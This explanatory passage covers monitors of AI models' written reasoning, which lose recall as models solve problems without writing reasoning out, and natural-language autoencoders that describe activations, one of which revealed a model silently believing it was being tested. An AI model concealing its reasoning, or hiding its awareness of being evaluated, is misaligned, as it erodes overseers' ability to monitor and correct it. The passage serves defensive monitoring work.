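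Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may already be losing recall. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. Builders who include a monitor of written reasoning in their detector should remeasure its recall after each update, even if its alarm rate has not changed.

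One response is to translate activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool made of two language models. One turns an activation into a description, the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped reveal cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

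According to Lindsey, tools that put activations into words now underlie some of the monitors Anthropic runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. One reason for caution is that training rewards reconstruction, which does not directly reward true or readable descriptions. Both parts of the tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built also start as copies of the monitored model, so describing every activation would take far more compute than running a probe. Such a tool is better suited to examining cases a probe has already flagged.
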